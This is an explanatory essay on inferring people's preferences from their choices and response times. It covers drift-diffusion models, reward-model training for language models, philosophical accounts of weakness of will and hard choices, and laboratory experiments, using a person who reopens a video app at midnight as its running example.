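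Imagine a marker on a line, starting at zero. "Open the app" lies b units to the right and "go to sleep" lies b units to the left. While the person decides, a steady push moves the marker towards the option they prefer, and random jolts knock it in both directions. The person chooses whichever end the marker reaches first, and the response time is how long that takes. In the notation of Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, the marker's position at time t is

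W(t) = vt + B(t)

where B(t) is the accumulated effect of the jolts. The drift v is the speed of the steady push and represents the strength of the preference. Researchers often assume that it is proportional to the difference in utility between the options, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains. The decision threshold b is how much evidence the person requires before choosing, or in other words their caution.

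Two formulas follow:

P(choosing the preferred option) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv))

mean response time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The formula for choices is the noisy rationality formula with 2b in place of α. It contains b and v only as a product, so someone who sees only how often a person picks each option can't tell great caution from a strong preference.

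Here are the formulas' results for three invented people. Carl is hasty and barely prefers one option. Dina is just as hasty but has a strong preference. Emil's preference is as strong as Dina's, but he is twice as cautious.

| | Threshold b | Drift v | Chooses the preferred option | Mean response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| Dina | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Emil | 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 1.00 |

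Carl takes about twice as long as Dina because the options are nearly equal for him. If everyone had the same threshold, a slow choice would suggest a close one. But Emil pauses as long as Carl, although his preference is ten times as strong. An assistant that read Emil's pauses as doubt would keep reopening questions he had settled.

A single pause is weak evidence even when the observer knows the threshold. Carl's response times have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.80, so he often decides as fast as Dina. An observer also can't tell from a pause whether the person chose the option they prefer, because with a fixed drift and threshold, the response time has the same distribution whichever end the marker reaches.

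The "preferred" option in this model is also just the one the marker drifts towards. Like noisy rationality, the model leaves out regret, so at best it measures a preference, not a value.

### Separating caution from preference

Response times and choices together reveal more than either alone. Score each choice as +1 if the person picks the preferred option and −1 if they pick the other. The average score is tanh(bv), and dividing it by the mean response time gives

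tanh(bv) ÷ [(b/v) × tanh(bv)] = v/b

This ratio is 0.2 for Carl, 2 for Dina and 1 for Emil. It ranks Carl and Dina correctly because they share a threshold, but it makes Emil's preference look half as strong as Dina's, although the two are equally strong. Someone with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 1 would also have a ratio of 1.

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out that the missing information is in how often the person makes each choice, because this depends on the product bv. Emil's odds of choosing the preferred option are about 2,981 to 1, and half the natural logarithm of 2,981 is 4, so bv = 4. His ratio v/b is 1. Multiplying bv by this ratio gives v² = 4, and dividing bv by it gives b² = 4, so v and b are both 2. The same steps give Carl a drift of 0.2 and a threshold of 1.

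But Emil picks the other option only about once in 3,000 choices, so an observer might wait years to learn the odds. Researchers avoid this wait by combining a person's choices between many different pairs of options. They assume that the drift depends in a fixed way on a few features of the options, such as price, and that the person's threshold stays the same throughout. They also fix the size of the random jolts at one unit. If jolts are larger when someone is tired, both the preference and the caution will look smaller than they are.

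Under these assumptions, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan proved an upper bound on the expected squared error in the estimated drift. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of choices, so ten times as many choices cut it to a tenth. Their method estimates v/b directly and still works if the marker starts at a random point instead of zero. A person may therefore lean one way or the other before each choice, provided these leanings average out, which a standing habit of reaching for the phone would not.

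One study used response times as well as choices to estimate people's patience. It used an existing dataset in which 100 people chose between a smaller sum of money now and $10 later. For each person, the researchers fitted a model to 100 choices and tested it on about 40 others. The model wrongly predicted 6.3% of the test choices when it used response times and 7.5% when it used choices alone, a difference of about half a choice in 40. For almost 90% of people, adding response times also raised the estimate of their patience.

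### Timing as a check on choices

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, needed much weaker assumptions. They asked when an observer can tell which option a person prefers on average if the person's wants vary from one occasion to the next. An observer who sees only choices and assumes nothing about how the wants vary can never tell, even if the person chooses one option most of the time.

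Suppose someone opens the video app on 60 nights out of 100. On those nights they want video more than sleep by 1 unit, and on the other 40 they want sleep more by 3 units. On average they prefer sleep by 0.6 units, though they usually choose video. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example with money, where a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time, yet the gamble's average utility is slightly higher than that of the sure payment.

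Response times can help if people decide faster when the difference between the options is larger, even if the observer doesn't know how much faster. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the observer then only needs to count the choices made within each possible time limit. If the person chose video more often than sleep within every limit, they prefer video on average.

For example, suppose the person chose video within five seconds on 20 nights and sleep within five seconds on 10. Within twenty seconds the counts are 45 and 25, and over all the nights they are 60 and 40. If video is also ahead at every limit in between, video passes. The proof relies on a choice within five seconds meaning that the difference that night was at least a certain size, which the observer doesn't know but which is the same for both options. If differences above any given size favour video more often than sleep,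 the average difference must favour video too.

The person who mildly wants video on 60 nights and badly wants sleep on 40 would fail the test, because their quickest choices would all be for sleep. Failing doesn't prove that they prefer sleep, because the test can only confirm a preference for the option they choose more often or give no answer. Still, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues showed that the test detects every true preference if the variation in wants is symmetric around its average, or if the person decides as the drift-diffusion model describes.

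Timing can even reveal a preference between options the person has never compared. Someone who picks sleep over a film slowly, but picks sleep over a news feed quickly, probably likes the film more than the news feed, because the slower choice suggests the film was closer to sleep in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues made this precise for symmetric variation. The observer must compare a particular percentile of the response times, since comparing averages could give the wrong answer. The percentile depends on how often the person chose sleep. It is the 25th if they chose sleep 80% of the time, and the 67th if they chose it 60% of the time.

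All this is hard to apply to the midnight record. The record shows when the person opened the app but not when they decided to sleep, so there is no response time for sleep to compare with the one for video. The test also assumes that a preference of a given strength takes equally long to act on, whichever option it favours. And it identifies an average of what the person wanted at the moments of choice, so temptation that is strong on most nights counts towards that average like any other want.

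### Other reasons for a slow answer

How much an observer can learn from timing depends on how much they know about the link between the speed of a choice and the strength of the preference behind it. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) worked out this relationship in general in *Time is Knowledge*. An observer who knew exactly how long a preference of each strength takes to act on could recover the full range of strengths from choices and their times. An observer who knows only that stronger preferences produce faster choices can establish some facts, but fewer.

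One of their applications concerns defaults. Suppose a video app has one version that plays the next episode automatically and another that stops unless the viewer presses a button. Each version pushes viewers towards one choice, so neither shows how many would rather keep watching. Benkert and colleagues proved that response times can reveal the true share if the two versions would push an indifferent viewer equally hard in opposite directions. Knowing this share could help a company choose the better default, though it wouldn't identify which viewers the default suits.

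People can be slow to answer for reasons other than weak preference. Some people are slower in general, which an observer can often correct for by timing them on a baseline question. The correction fails if two groups answer the baseline equally fast but one of them finds the real question more confusing.

Some choices also take longer because they are more complicated. Almost anyone can choose quickly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar, though the extra dollar matters little. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, even for someone who cares a lot about the difference. If people notice how complicated a choice is before they start and adjust their effort, stronger preferences may not produce faster choices.

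Finally, people may act on instinct in one case and think carefully in another. In the midnight case, opening the app may be a reflex and closing it a considered decision. Comparing their speeds would then partly measure the difference between reflex and thought, as well as how much the person wants video or sleep.

### Timing without names

The methods so far need many choices by the same person or group. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) asked what response times can add when each person makes a single anonymous choice. They had in mind the training of AI language models, where developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and fit one reward function to the pooled choices. The usual method assumes that everyone wants the same thing and that their choices differ only by random error.

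The usual method goes wrong if the 100 nights in the earlier example are replaced with 100 people. Sixty prefer answer A with a drift of 1, forty prefer answer B with a drift of 3, and all have a threshold of 1. Answer A wins about 53% of the comparisons, so the method concludes that A is slightly better, but the average drift favours B by 0.6. Echenique and colleagues explain that pooling choices ranks options by how often they win (the Borda rule), not by average utility. More data doesn't correct this, because choices alone don't show how strongly people feel.

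Their response times do give a sign of it. In this example, the people who prefer B take 0.33 on average and those who prefer A take 0.76. Dividing the average choice by the average time works for a single person, but for the whole group it gives 0.1 in favour of A, which is still the wrong answer.

Echenique and colleagues instead weight each choice by its speed before averaging:

estimated average preference = average of z × w(t)

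Here z is +1 for A and −1 for B, and w(t) is a weight that depends on the response time and the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a choice made in 0.25 units of time has a weight of 3.0. The weight falls to 1.0 at 0.5, to 0.16 at 1, and to 0.004 at 2, so very slow choices hardly count. They proved that this average is correct in expectation however preferences vary across the population, and that no other smooth weighting has this property for every strength of preference. With enough people like the hundred above, the average would correctly show B ahead by 0.6.

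Calculating the weights requires a value for the threshold, which the method estimates from the same data by focusing on the fastest choices. Their timing depends mainly on how far the marker has to travel, and much less on the strength of the preference. The threshold estimate converges slowly. In simulations with up to ten million choices, the full method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the choice-only method's error levelled off.

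The paper describes response times as "essentially free to record" and as requiring "zero user tracking or identification". The mathematics supports this in an important sense, because the method uses the two options, the choice and the time, and never needs to link one choice to another. That is far less information than a year-long record of someone's late nights. But somebody still has to present the options and time the responses, and whether the records are anonymous in practice depends on what else that party stores with them.

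### When thresholds differ

The guarantee depends on everyone having the same threshold, which is unlikely given how much people differ in caution. Echenique and colleagues found that when thresholds differ, their estimate settles on the lowest one in the population with enough data, so the method treats everyone as if they were as hasty as the hastiest person.

This shrinks the influence of cautious people. Suppose the lowest threshold is 1, and people like Emil have a threshold of 2 and a drift of 2. Using the weights for a threshold of 1, the method would count their average preference as about 0.4 instead of 2. A developer who trained an assistant on such data would unintentionally give these cautious people about a fifth of the influence they should have.

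If all the thresholds are close together, the error is small. Echenique and colleagues also suggest estimating a separate threshold for each group, defined for example by task type or demographics. This would help if caution varied mainly between groups and not within them. But a developer has to collect information about people to sort them by demographics, which gives up some of the privacy that made the method attractive.

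Reading time causes another problem. A person has to read the options before weighing them, and even a fixed reading delay makes the basic estimate of the threshold grow without limit as data accumulates. Echenique and colleagues derived a corrected estimate for a delay that is the same for everyone, but left open the case where the delay varies from person to person, as it would with long answers from a chatbot.

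They tested the method on the same choices between money now and $10 later, 13,793 in all, made by 98 people. They drew samples of up to 5,000 choices, discarded the identities, and estimated how heavily the group weighed money against delay. For comparison, they fitted a separate model to each participant's choices and averaged the results. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement about the relative weights, the method with response times reached about 0.998, and the choice-only method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994.

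Both scores are very high, so ignoring the differences between people did little harm in this case. However, the scores were measured against preferences estimated from choices, not the participants' true preferences, which nobody knows. The result still shows that the timing data contained some usable information about the group, even though real people only roughly follow the drift-diffusion model.

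### An average describes nobody in particular

An assistant can't use the anonymous method to learn what its own user wants. In the example with two answers, the average preference is 0.6 in favour of B, but none of the hundred people has exactly that preference, and sixty of them prefer A.

The individual terms in the average don't reliably show a person's preference either. Dina's drift is 2, yet a single choice of hers would count as 3.0 if she took 0.25 and as 0.16 if she took 1. Such errors cancel out over thousands of people, but not in a single choice. To estimate Dina's own preference, an observer would need many choices known to be hers, such as the 100 per person that Echenique, Fallah and Jordan used. The anonymous method avoids such a linked record.

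A developer could still use a population average to decide how an assistant should behave towards someone it knows nothing about. For instance, the average might show that people on the whole strongly prefer an assistant that doesn't suggest another episode after midnight. But the developer couldn't tell from it whether a particular person at midnight had given in to temptation or changed their mind.

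### Adapting to people unlike those in the training data

Developers train language models using reward models, which are programs that predict which of two answers people will prefer. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) wanted a reward model that could adapt to a new type of person from a few examples of that type's choices, without retraining.

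They proved that a simple version of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, can't always do this from choices alone. Even with unlimited examples, its predictions stay wrong for some types of people. As a preference gets stronger, the average choice flattens out towards always picking the same option. The network can only rescale the averages it receives, which doesn't undo the flattening. Dividing the average choice by the average response time does, because the result is proportional to the drift when the threshold is fixed. With that ratio as its input, the network can learn to adapt correctly to any type of person.

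Sun and colleagues' proof shows a limit of the simple network they analysed. It doesn't establish their broader claim that adaptation from choices alone is fundamentally impossible. In their set-up the threshold is fixed and known, so an ordinary logistic regression could recover a new type's preferences from enough varied choices.

Their experiments suggest that timing can still be useful in practice. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the choices of simulated people. Adding response times raised its accuracy on unfamiliar types of people from 69.4% to 87.5%, but slightly lowered it on familiar types, from 92.5% to 90.5%. They also used data from 42 real people choosing between pairs of snacks. Given 16 example choices from an unfamiliar group, the model correctly predicted 63.1% of the group's other choices without response times and 70.5% with them. With only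 four examples, the gain shrank from 7.4 percentage points to 2.4.

This method also depends on more than one person's pauses. The theory averages the choices and response times of several people who share the same preferences and answer the same questions, so someone has to know which people to group. In the snack data, the researchers had also asked participants beforehand to rate how much they liked each food, and the model used those ratings to describe the options.

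Sun and colleagues also warn that response times may be hard to measure reliably outside the laboratory, whereas Echenique and colleagues call them essentially free. Both can be right, since a timestamp is easy to record but may not mark when a decision started or ended, as with the forty seconds at midnight.

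## What philosophers say about weakness of will and changes of mind

Noisy rationality and the drift-diffusion model both leave out what a person thinks they ought to do. Philosophers have disagreed since Plato about whether people can freely act against that judgement. If they can't, an observer could infer people's judgements from their choices, but otherwise the observer needs other evidence.

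### Acting against one's better judgement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that no one who believes a better course is open to them will continue with a worse one. The twentieth-century philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* explains. Hare held that judgements like "I ought to sleep" exist to guide conduct. Sincerely accepting one means giving oneself a command, and sincerely accepting a command means carrying it out if one can. On this view, a person who says they ought to sleep but reopens an app either couldn't stop themselves or didn't really think they ought to sleep, and perhaps meant only that other people would say so.

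J. L. Austin described a case that seems to fit neither explanation. At a college dinner, the ice cream is divided into one segment per diner, and he takes two, without losing control or snatching at the food. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse", he wrote. An assistant that looks for hesitation could miss such cases, since someone who gives in calmly may not pause at all.

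According to the encyclopedia article *Weakness of the Will*, Aristotle contrasted the akratic person with the self-controlled one, who masters temptations that defeat most people. He also distinguished self-control from temperance, since a temperate person has no strong contrary desires to master. A temperate person would close the video app and feel no pull to return, while a self-controlled person would feel the pull and go to sleep anyway, perhaps after a long pause. An observer could tell from the pause that the person was in conflict, but not which side they thought was right.

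In 1970, Donald Davidson tried to explain how akrasia is possible. He started from two plausible principles. The first is that if people want to do one thing more than another and believe they are free to do either, then if they intentionally do one of them, it will be the one they want more. The second is that if they judge one thing to be better, they want to do it more. Together these seem to rule out akrasia. Davidson's solution was to distinguish the judgement "given everything I've considered, sleep looks better" from the judgement "sleep is better". The akratic person makes the first judgement but not the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this person to Hercule Poirot when all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard but he hasn't yet concluded that Mustard is guilty. Akratic people are irrational because they fail to do what their own reasons support, but they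 don't contradict themselves.

Most later philosophers think Davidson's account explains too little. Michael Bratman imagined Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain, but he is drinking anyway. Davidson's account can't describe Sam, because he has already concluded that abstaining is best. Someone who only watched Sam would miss this judgement, which he revealed because a friend asked.

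Alfred Mele explained how people like Sam are possible by arguing that a desire can move someone more strongly than they think its object deserves, for instance because the reward is close at hand (the pattern that hyperbolic discounting describes). But the further desires diverge from judgements, the harder it is to explain how akrasia differs from compulsion. Tamar Schapiro's more radical view is that weak-willed people stop deliberating and let their inclinations take over. If that happened at midnight, there may be no fact about what the person thought best when they reopened the app.

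### Breaking a resolution

Richard Holton thinks philosophers who set out to study weakness of will have instead studied akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) describes two people who are convinced that they should give up meat but go on eating it. One has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps succumbing. The other cheerfully admits to being inconsistent and has never intended to stop. Both are akratic, but Holton expects us to call only the first weak-willed.

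The difference is that only the first made a *resolution*, which Holton defines as an intention formed partly to defeat contrary desires that the person expects to have. On his account, people show weakness of will when they unreasonably revise a resolution in response to those desires. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because another now appeals is merely fickle. Abandoning a resolution can also be reasonable. Holton's example is a person who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one.

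Holton's account might suit an assistant, because people often leave a record of their resolutions when they set alarms or put time limits on apps. If someone set a limit at nine in the evening and overrode it at midnight, the record would show that they went back on a resolution. But it wouldn't show whether doing so was unreasonable, which for Holton depends partly on what they should have done.

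Holton's account also weakens the distinction that the usual definition of akrasia draws between temptation and a change of mind. He points out that temptation can corrupt judgement, so that people sincerely approve of something they would have rejected when calmer. Alison McIntyre argues that people who give in to temptation are typically more rational if they admit it is a mistake than if they talk themselves into believing it is fine. An assistant that always accepted the latest stated judgement would therefore challenge people who admit they are making a mistake, while going along with those who rationalise it.

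The forty-second pause is ambiguous on this account too. Holton thinks people keep difficult resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them. Someone might spend the pause reminding themselves of a resolution or reconsidering it, and the first easily leads to the second. Holton also cites experiments in which thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in, at least when those benefits weren't much larger than the benefits of yielding. So an assistant that interrupted the pause with a list of reasons to sleep could make the person more likely to stay up.

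Other philosophers dispute parts of this. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the basic failure and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that an intention not to reconsider is as vulnerable to temptation as the original intention. Holton and May, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, ran experiments on how people use the term and concluded that Holton's earlier definition wasn't quite right. The ordinary idea seems to be a loose cluster, with several factors affecting whether people apply it. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, adds that people can be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement. For example, a person might resolve to finish a series tonight, think it a bad idea throughout, and keep watching until four in the morning. An observer who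 took their persistence for approval would misread them.

Harry Frankfurt proposed another way to decide which side of a conflict is the person's own. People have desires about their desires, especially about which ones should move them to act. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving, while a willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. Both take the drug, so their behaviour may look the same. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, abstract values, and a layer that includes higher-order preferences like these along with identities and long-term commitments. Any of the layers can conflict. But a desire about a desire may have no special authority. Someone might want to stop wanting late-night television only because a parent used to call it lazy.

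### When the weak act is the better one

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is the standard counterexample to a rule these accounts make tempting, that an assistant should side with a person's reflective judgement when it conflicts with what they feel like doing. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. He believes he ought to turn Jim in, mainly because he thinks Jim is Miss Watson's property, and he feels guilty for not doing so. But he protects Jim when the moment comes, which is a lapse by his own standards. An assistant that sided with his reflective judgement would have helped him report his friend.

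Huck's judgement was morally wrong, and it also misrepresented what he valued, because it left out his affection for Jim, a large part of what he cared about. Nomy Arpaly gives a second case that doesn't depend on morality. Emily has always thought it best to do a PhD in chemistry. She becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to persevere. In fact her talents don't suit the career, and she is very different from the people who thrive in the programme. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement but does what she has most reason to do. Arpaly argues that a person's best judgement is "just another belief", and that quitting fits more of Emily's other beliefs and desires than staying would.

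Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still defective, because she ignores her own conclusion. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't justify the rule. Her judgement can still be wrong, and an assistant that helped her stay enrolled would be helping her with the wrong thing.

Emily is perhaps the best philosophical case for reading behaviour, since her months of low motivation reveal something that her answers don't. But a student who loves chemistry and is depressed could behave the same way, as could one who finds the third year hard, as many do. Arpaly also tells us about Emily's talents and colleagues, which is why she can say that Emily should quit. The two cases show that an observer shouldn't always side with the reflective self, but they don't support always siding with the impulse, which would mean siding with the cravings of everyone who is trying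 to stop smoking.

### Hard choices

So far, every reading of the midnight episode has assumed that one option was better for the person. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that this isn't always so. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) explains her view that the options in a hard choice are *on a par*, meaning that each has value and they can be compared, but neither is better. Choosing between careers in law and botany might be like this. More information wouldn't settle the choice, because the difficulty doesn't come from ignorance. The person has to commit to one option, and Chang thinks that this commitment can make the option worth choosing.

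The standard theory of choice in economics requires *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. The drift-diffusion model makes a similar assumption when it gives every choice a drift. On that view, a person who pauses for a long time still has a definite ranking, perhaps a very close one, and a patient enough observer could find it.

Being on a par differs from being equal. If video and sleep were exactly equal for someone, any small improvement to one, such as an episode without adverts, would make it the better option. If they are on a par, the person may stay just as torn. An assistant could in principle test for this difference, but it would take a great many nights, because a person who chooses with random errors would also respond only slightly to a small improvement.

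In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Chang. She imagines someone choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful, with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky, with a long commute but close to nature. The person may prefer the small flat after an annoying journey and the large one after seeing pictures of nature at the estate agent's. A definite ranking would imply an exact floor area at which the larger flat becomes the better choice, and Thoma thinks many people's attitudes don't determine one. Switching back and forth then need not go against their interests, provided the switching has no downsides of its own.

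If either of them is right, some pauses have no hidden preference behind them, and quick choices may not either. According to a review of Holton's later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people often choose without judging their choice to be the best, usually because they don't have time to work out which option is best.

### Looking for a rational self inside

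Economists who study irrational behaviour often hope to work out what a person would have chosen had they made no errors. This is called *preference purification*. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made "nudges" popular, say people make these errors because they lack full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability or complete self-control. An observer removes the effects of these errors and treats what remains as the person's true preferences. The program that Evans and colleagues wrote to infer what Alice and Beth wanted for lunch does something similar for present bias.

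Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no consistent preferences to recover beneath people's inconsistent choices. In one experiment they discuss, students who had just received a coffee mug asked a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being told that you own a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier. Here too, we can't tell from the inconsistency which choice was the mistake.

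Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much healthier the fruit is, but he still has to weigh pleasure against health. They know of no argument that reasoning alone must determine how much weight each gets. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, and purifying Joe's preferences would leave them as dependent on the display as before. Infante and colleagues conclude that purification presupposes an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how this agent comes by its preferences.

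They accept that some mistakes are clear. If two companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake. There is no measure like price to show whether watching something at midnight is a mistake.

One target of the critique was the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended purification. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to his response, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Beck defends purification differently in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (2023), by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist can then describe purified preferences as ones that meet a standard of coherence, without claiming that there is a perfect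 reasoner inside the person.

That seems to answer the charge of bad psychology, but Thoma shows that a problem remains. She grants for the sake of argument that people ought to have consistent preferences, since otherwise an estate agent could charge them a fee every time they switched flats. But there may be several ways to become consistent, and the person's present attitudes may not favour any of them. An economist who picks one is deciding for the person. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier option. An assistant would be making the same assumption if it treated sleep as the true preference and video as the error.

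The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel propose a more modest method. They discard choices that a person made while their ability to process information or carry out their plans was impaired, then rank two options only if the person's remaining choices between them agree across contexts. An assistant using this method would sometimes have to conclude that it didn't know what to recommend. Someone would still have to decide whether being tired at midnight counts as an impairment.

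### Which self to follow

People's aspirations also change, so an adviser must also decide which ones to serve. Lang imagines an AI adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become. A lapsed vegetarian asks it whether to accept a meat dish from a generous host. The adviser mentions the user's hope of giving up meat, and the user replies that this isn't who they are. Perhaps the adviser got the user wrong from the start, or the user's values have changed, or the user is disowning a value they still hold because it has become inconvenient.

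Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor", holding people to the values they began with and perhaps stopping them from growing, or "chase the horizon", accepting every revision, including excuses. Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user, supporting by default the values the user has endorsed on reflection but letting the user challenge them. A sudden, large and unexplained change would need more explanation than a small one. If the evidence remained unclear, the adviser would leave its models unchanged.

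The proposal depends on recognising excuses. Lang suggests that a feeling of having betrayed oneself points to akrasia, while feeling estranged from the old aspiration points to a real change. Lang admits that these signs are unreliable, because Huck felt guilty about the best thing he did. Akrasia could also go undetected, since a person who has rationalised successfully may feel no conflict. Lang has not tested the method on real users.

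An adviser could also change the values it is trying to identify. Lang warns that users may accept its false claims about them because it seems to know them so well, and that the claims may then come true. Kanwal and Tran point out that even the wording of a question can shape the preference it is meant to measure. They would judge an assistant partly by whether people reflectively endorse how their preferences develop under its influence. But by then the assistant will have helped shape the people whose endorsement it needs.

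### Five readings of one reversal

The table below lists evidence that could distinguish five explanations of the midnight reversal. Social pressure could explain either action. The person may have closed the app because a partner disapproves, or reopened it because friends will discuss the episode tomorrow.

| Reading | What would tell it apart | Could watching supply this? | Could asking supply this? |
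|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | The person still thought sleep was better, or had resolved to sleep and gave up without good reason | In part. A time limit they set and then overrode shows a broken resolution, but not that breaking it was unreasonable | Often, if the question comes the next day. At midnight they may be rationalising |
| Changed mind | The new judgement lasts, and the person still accepts the reasons for it when the temptation has passed | In part. They may stop setting the limit, but people who have given up trying do the same | Usually, if someone asks at a calm moment whether they still want the limit |
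| Hard choice | A small improvement to either option leaves the person torn, and they regard neither choice as a mistake | Hardly. It would take very many nights, and random errors look similar | Probably, if "neither is better" is one of the answers on offer |
| New information | Between closing and reopening the app, the person learned something that bears on the choice | Often, but only by reading private material such as a message that cancels a morning meeting | Yes, and without access to the messages |
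| Social pressure | The person would choose differently if nobody else knew or minded | In part. Comparing evenings alone with evenings in company means recording other people too | Only if they trust that the answer will stay private, and can tell other people's standards from their own |

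## What laboratory experiments show about watching people and asking them

In a laboratory, researchers know when a person first saw the options, so they can measure the response time that is missing from the midnight record. They can also ask the person to describe what they want, then test whether that description or the person's observed behavior better predicts their next choice. Pauses and past choices both improve predictions, though often by only a few percentage points. Predicting a choice is easier than finding out what someone values, and most of these experiments test only prediction.

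### Predicting choices from pauses

Economists usually predict choices with a logistic model based on past choices, ignoring how long those choices took. In *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, Clithero (2018) used experimental data to test whether adding response times and switching to the drift-diffusion model would better predict choices in new situations. It did, according to the title of a conference abstract on the work, *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*.

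*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* describes a similar comparison in a series of consumer choice experiments. The drift-diffusion model again predicted choices more accurately. The improvement was larger for people whose data had not been used to fit the model than for new choices by people whose data had, so timing may be most useful to an assistant with a new user.

Timing should also help when someone's choices hardly vary. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows people one product at a time. Shoppers skip nearly everything, so a skip alone reveals little about how much they disliked the product, but a fast skip suggests stronger dislike than a slow one.

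The paper tests a program that must find a person's favourite among several options within a fixed amount of that person's time. The program asks the person to choose between two options at a time, drops the options that look least promising and asks again. On three datasets of human choices, it picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times as well as choices. The paper also tests a version that used only choices and concentrated on pairs that seemed close, since those choices are the most informative. It did worse, partly because people take longer over close choices and so answer fewer questions in the time available.

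However, the researchers simulated the answers to the program's questions, using a drift-diffusion model fitted to each participant's earlier choices. The result therefore shows how much timing helps if people decide as the model describes, but the experiment didn't test how closely they do.

### How people read one another's pauses

People use pauses to judge each other's preferences too, as Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) found in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*. In their first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone taking 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds to choose between two bowls. They rated how strongly the person preferred the chosen item, from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strong preference). Each extra second lowered the rating by about 2.9 points. About one participant in ten gave the maximum rating every time, regardless of the delay.

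In the second experiment, 478 people predicted a choice they hadn't seen. In one version, the person in the videos took A over B after 3 seconds and A over C after 9 seconds. The slower decision suggests that C was closer to A in value than B was. On a scale where 50 meant that B and C were equally likely and 100 meant that C was very likely, the average answer was 58. When the choices alone settled the question, as when the person took B over A and A over C, the average rose to between 72 and 75 in favour of the right option. The participants therefore used the delays, but relied much more on the choices.

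Gates and colleagues also tested whether people allow for caution. In three more experiments, each with about 480 participants, they described the chooser as either careful or careless that day. As the drift-diffusion model implies, participants in all three experiments inferred a stronger preference from the same decision speed when the chooser was careful. The model also implies that differences in speed should matter more for careful choosers, but only one experiment found this, and the effect was small. That experiment used text messages, and only a quarter of participants recognised a careless chooser in at least three cases out of four.

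As with Alice and Beth's lunches, there was no known preference to check the participants' answers against. The person in the videos waited a set number of seconds before choosing from the bowls, and the participants never learned what the bowls contained.

Observers may be able to infer someone's preferences without seeing what they chose. In an experiment reported by Neuroscience News, participants learned the preferences of people who had decided how to share money with someone else. They could do this when they knew only the options and the decision times, although they predicted best when they also saw the decisions. Decision times are informative because a long delay suggests that the person was torn between the options, and a series of such delays indicates roughly where their preference switches from one to the other. Deleting the choices from a log but keeping the timestamps may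 therefore protect people less than it seems to if the reader knows the options.

### Training reward models on speed

The reward models used to train language models usually learn which of two answers an annotator preferred, but not by how much. *ResponseRank* is a method that also teaches them how strong the preference was, using response times or some other clue.

Some annotators are slower than others, so the method compares response times only within each annotator's work. It sorts that annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences in value for the faster ones. It uses only the order, so a ten-minute delay has the same effect as any other time that ranks last. If a comparison has no response time, the method treats it as an ordinary choice. Developers need to know who made each comparison to sort them, but they can discard the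 identities afterwards.

With simulated response times, the method matched the standard method's results using 61–83% of the data, even though some of the simulated annotators were much faster than others. Performance fell when the researchers shuffled the times, which suggests that the improvement came from the timing.

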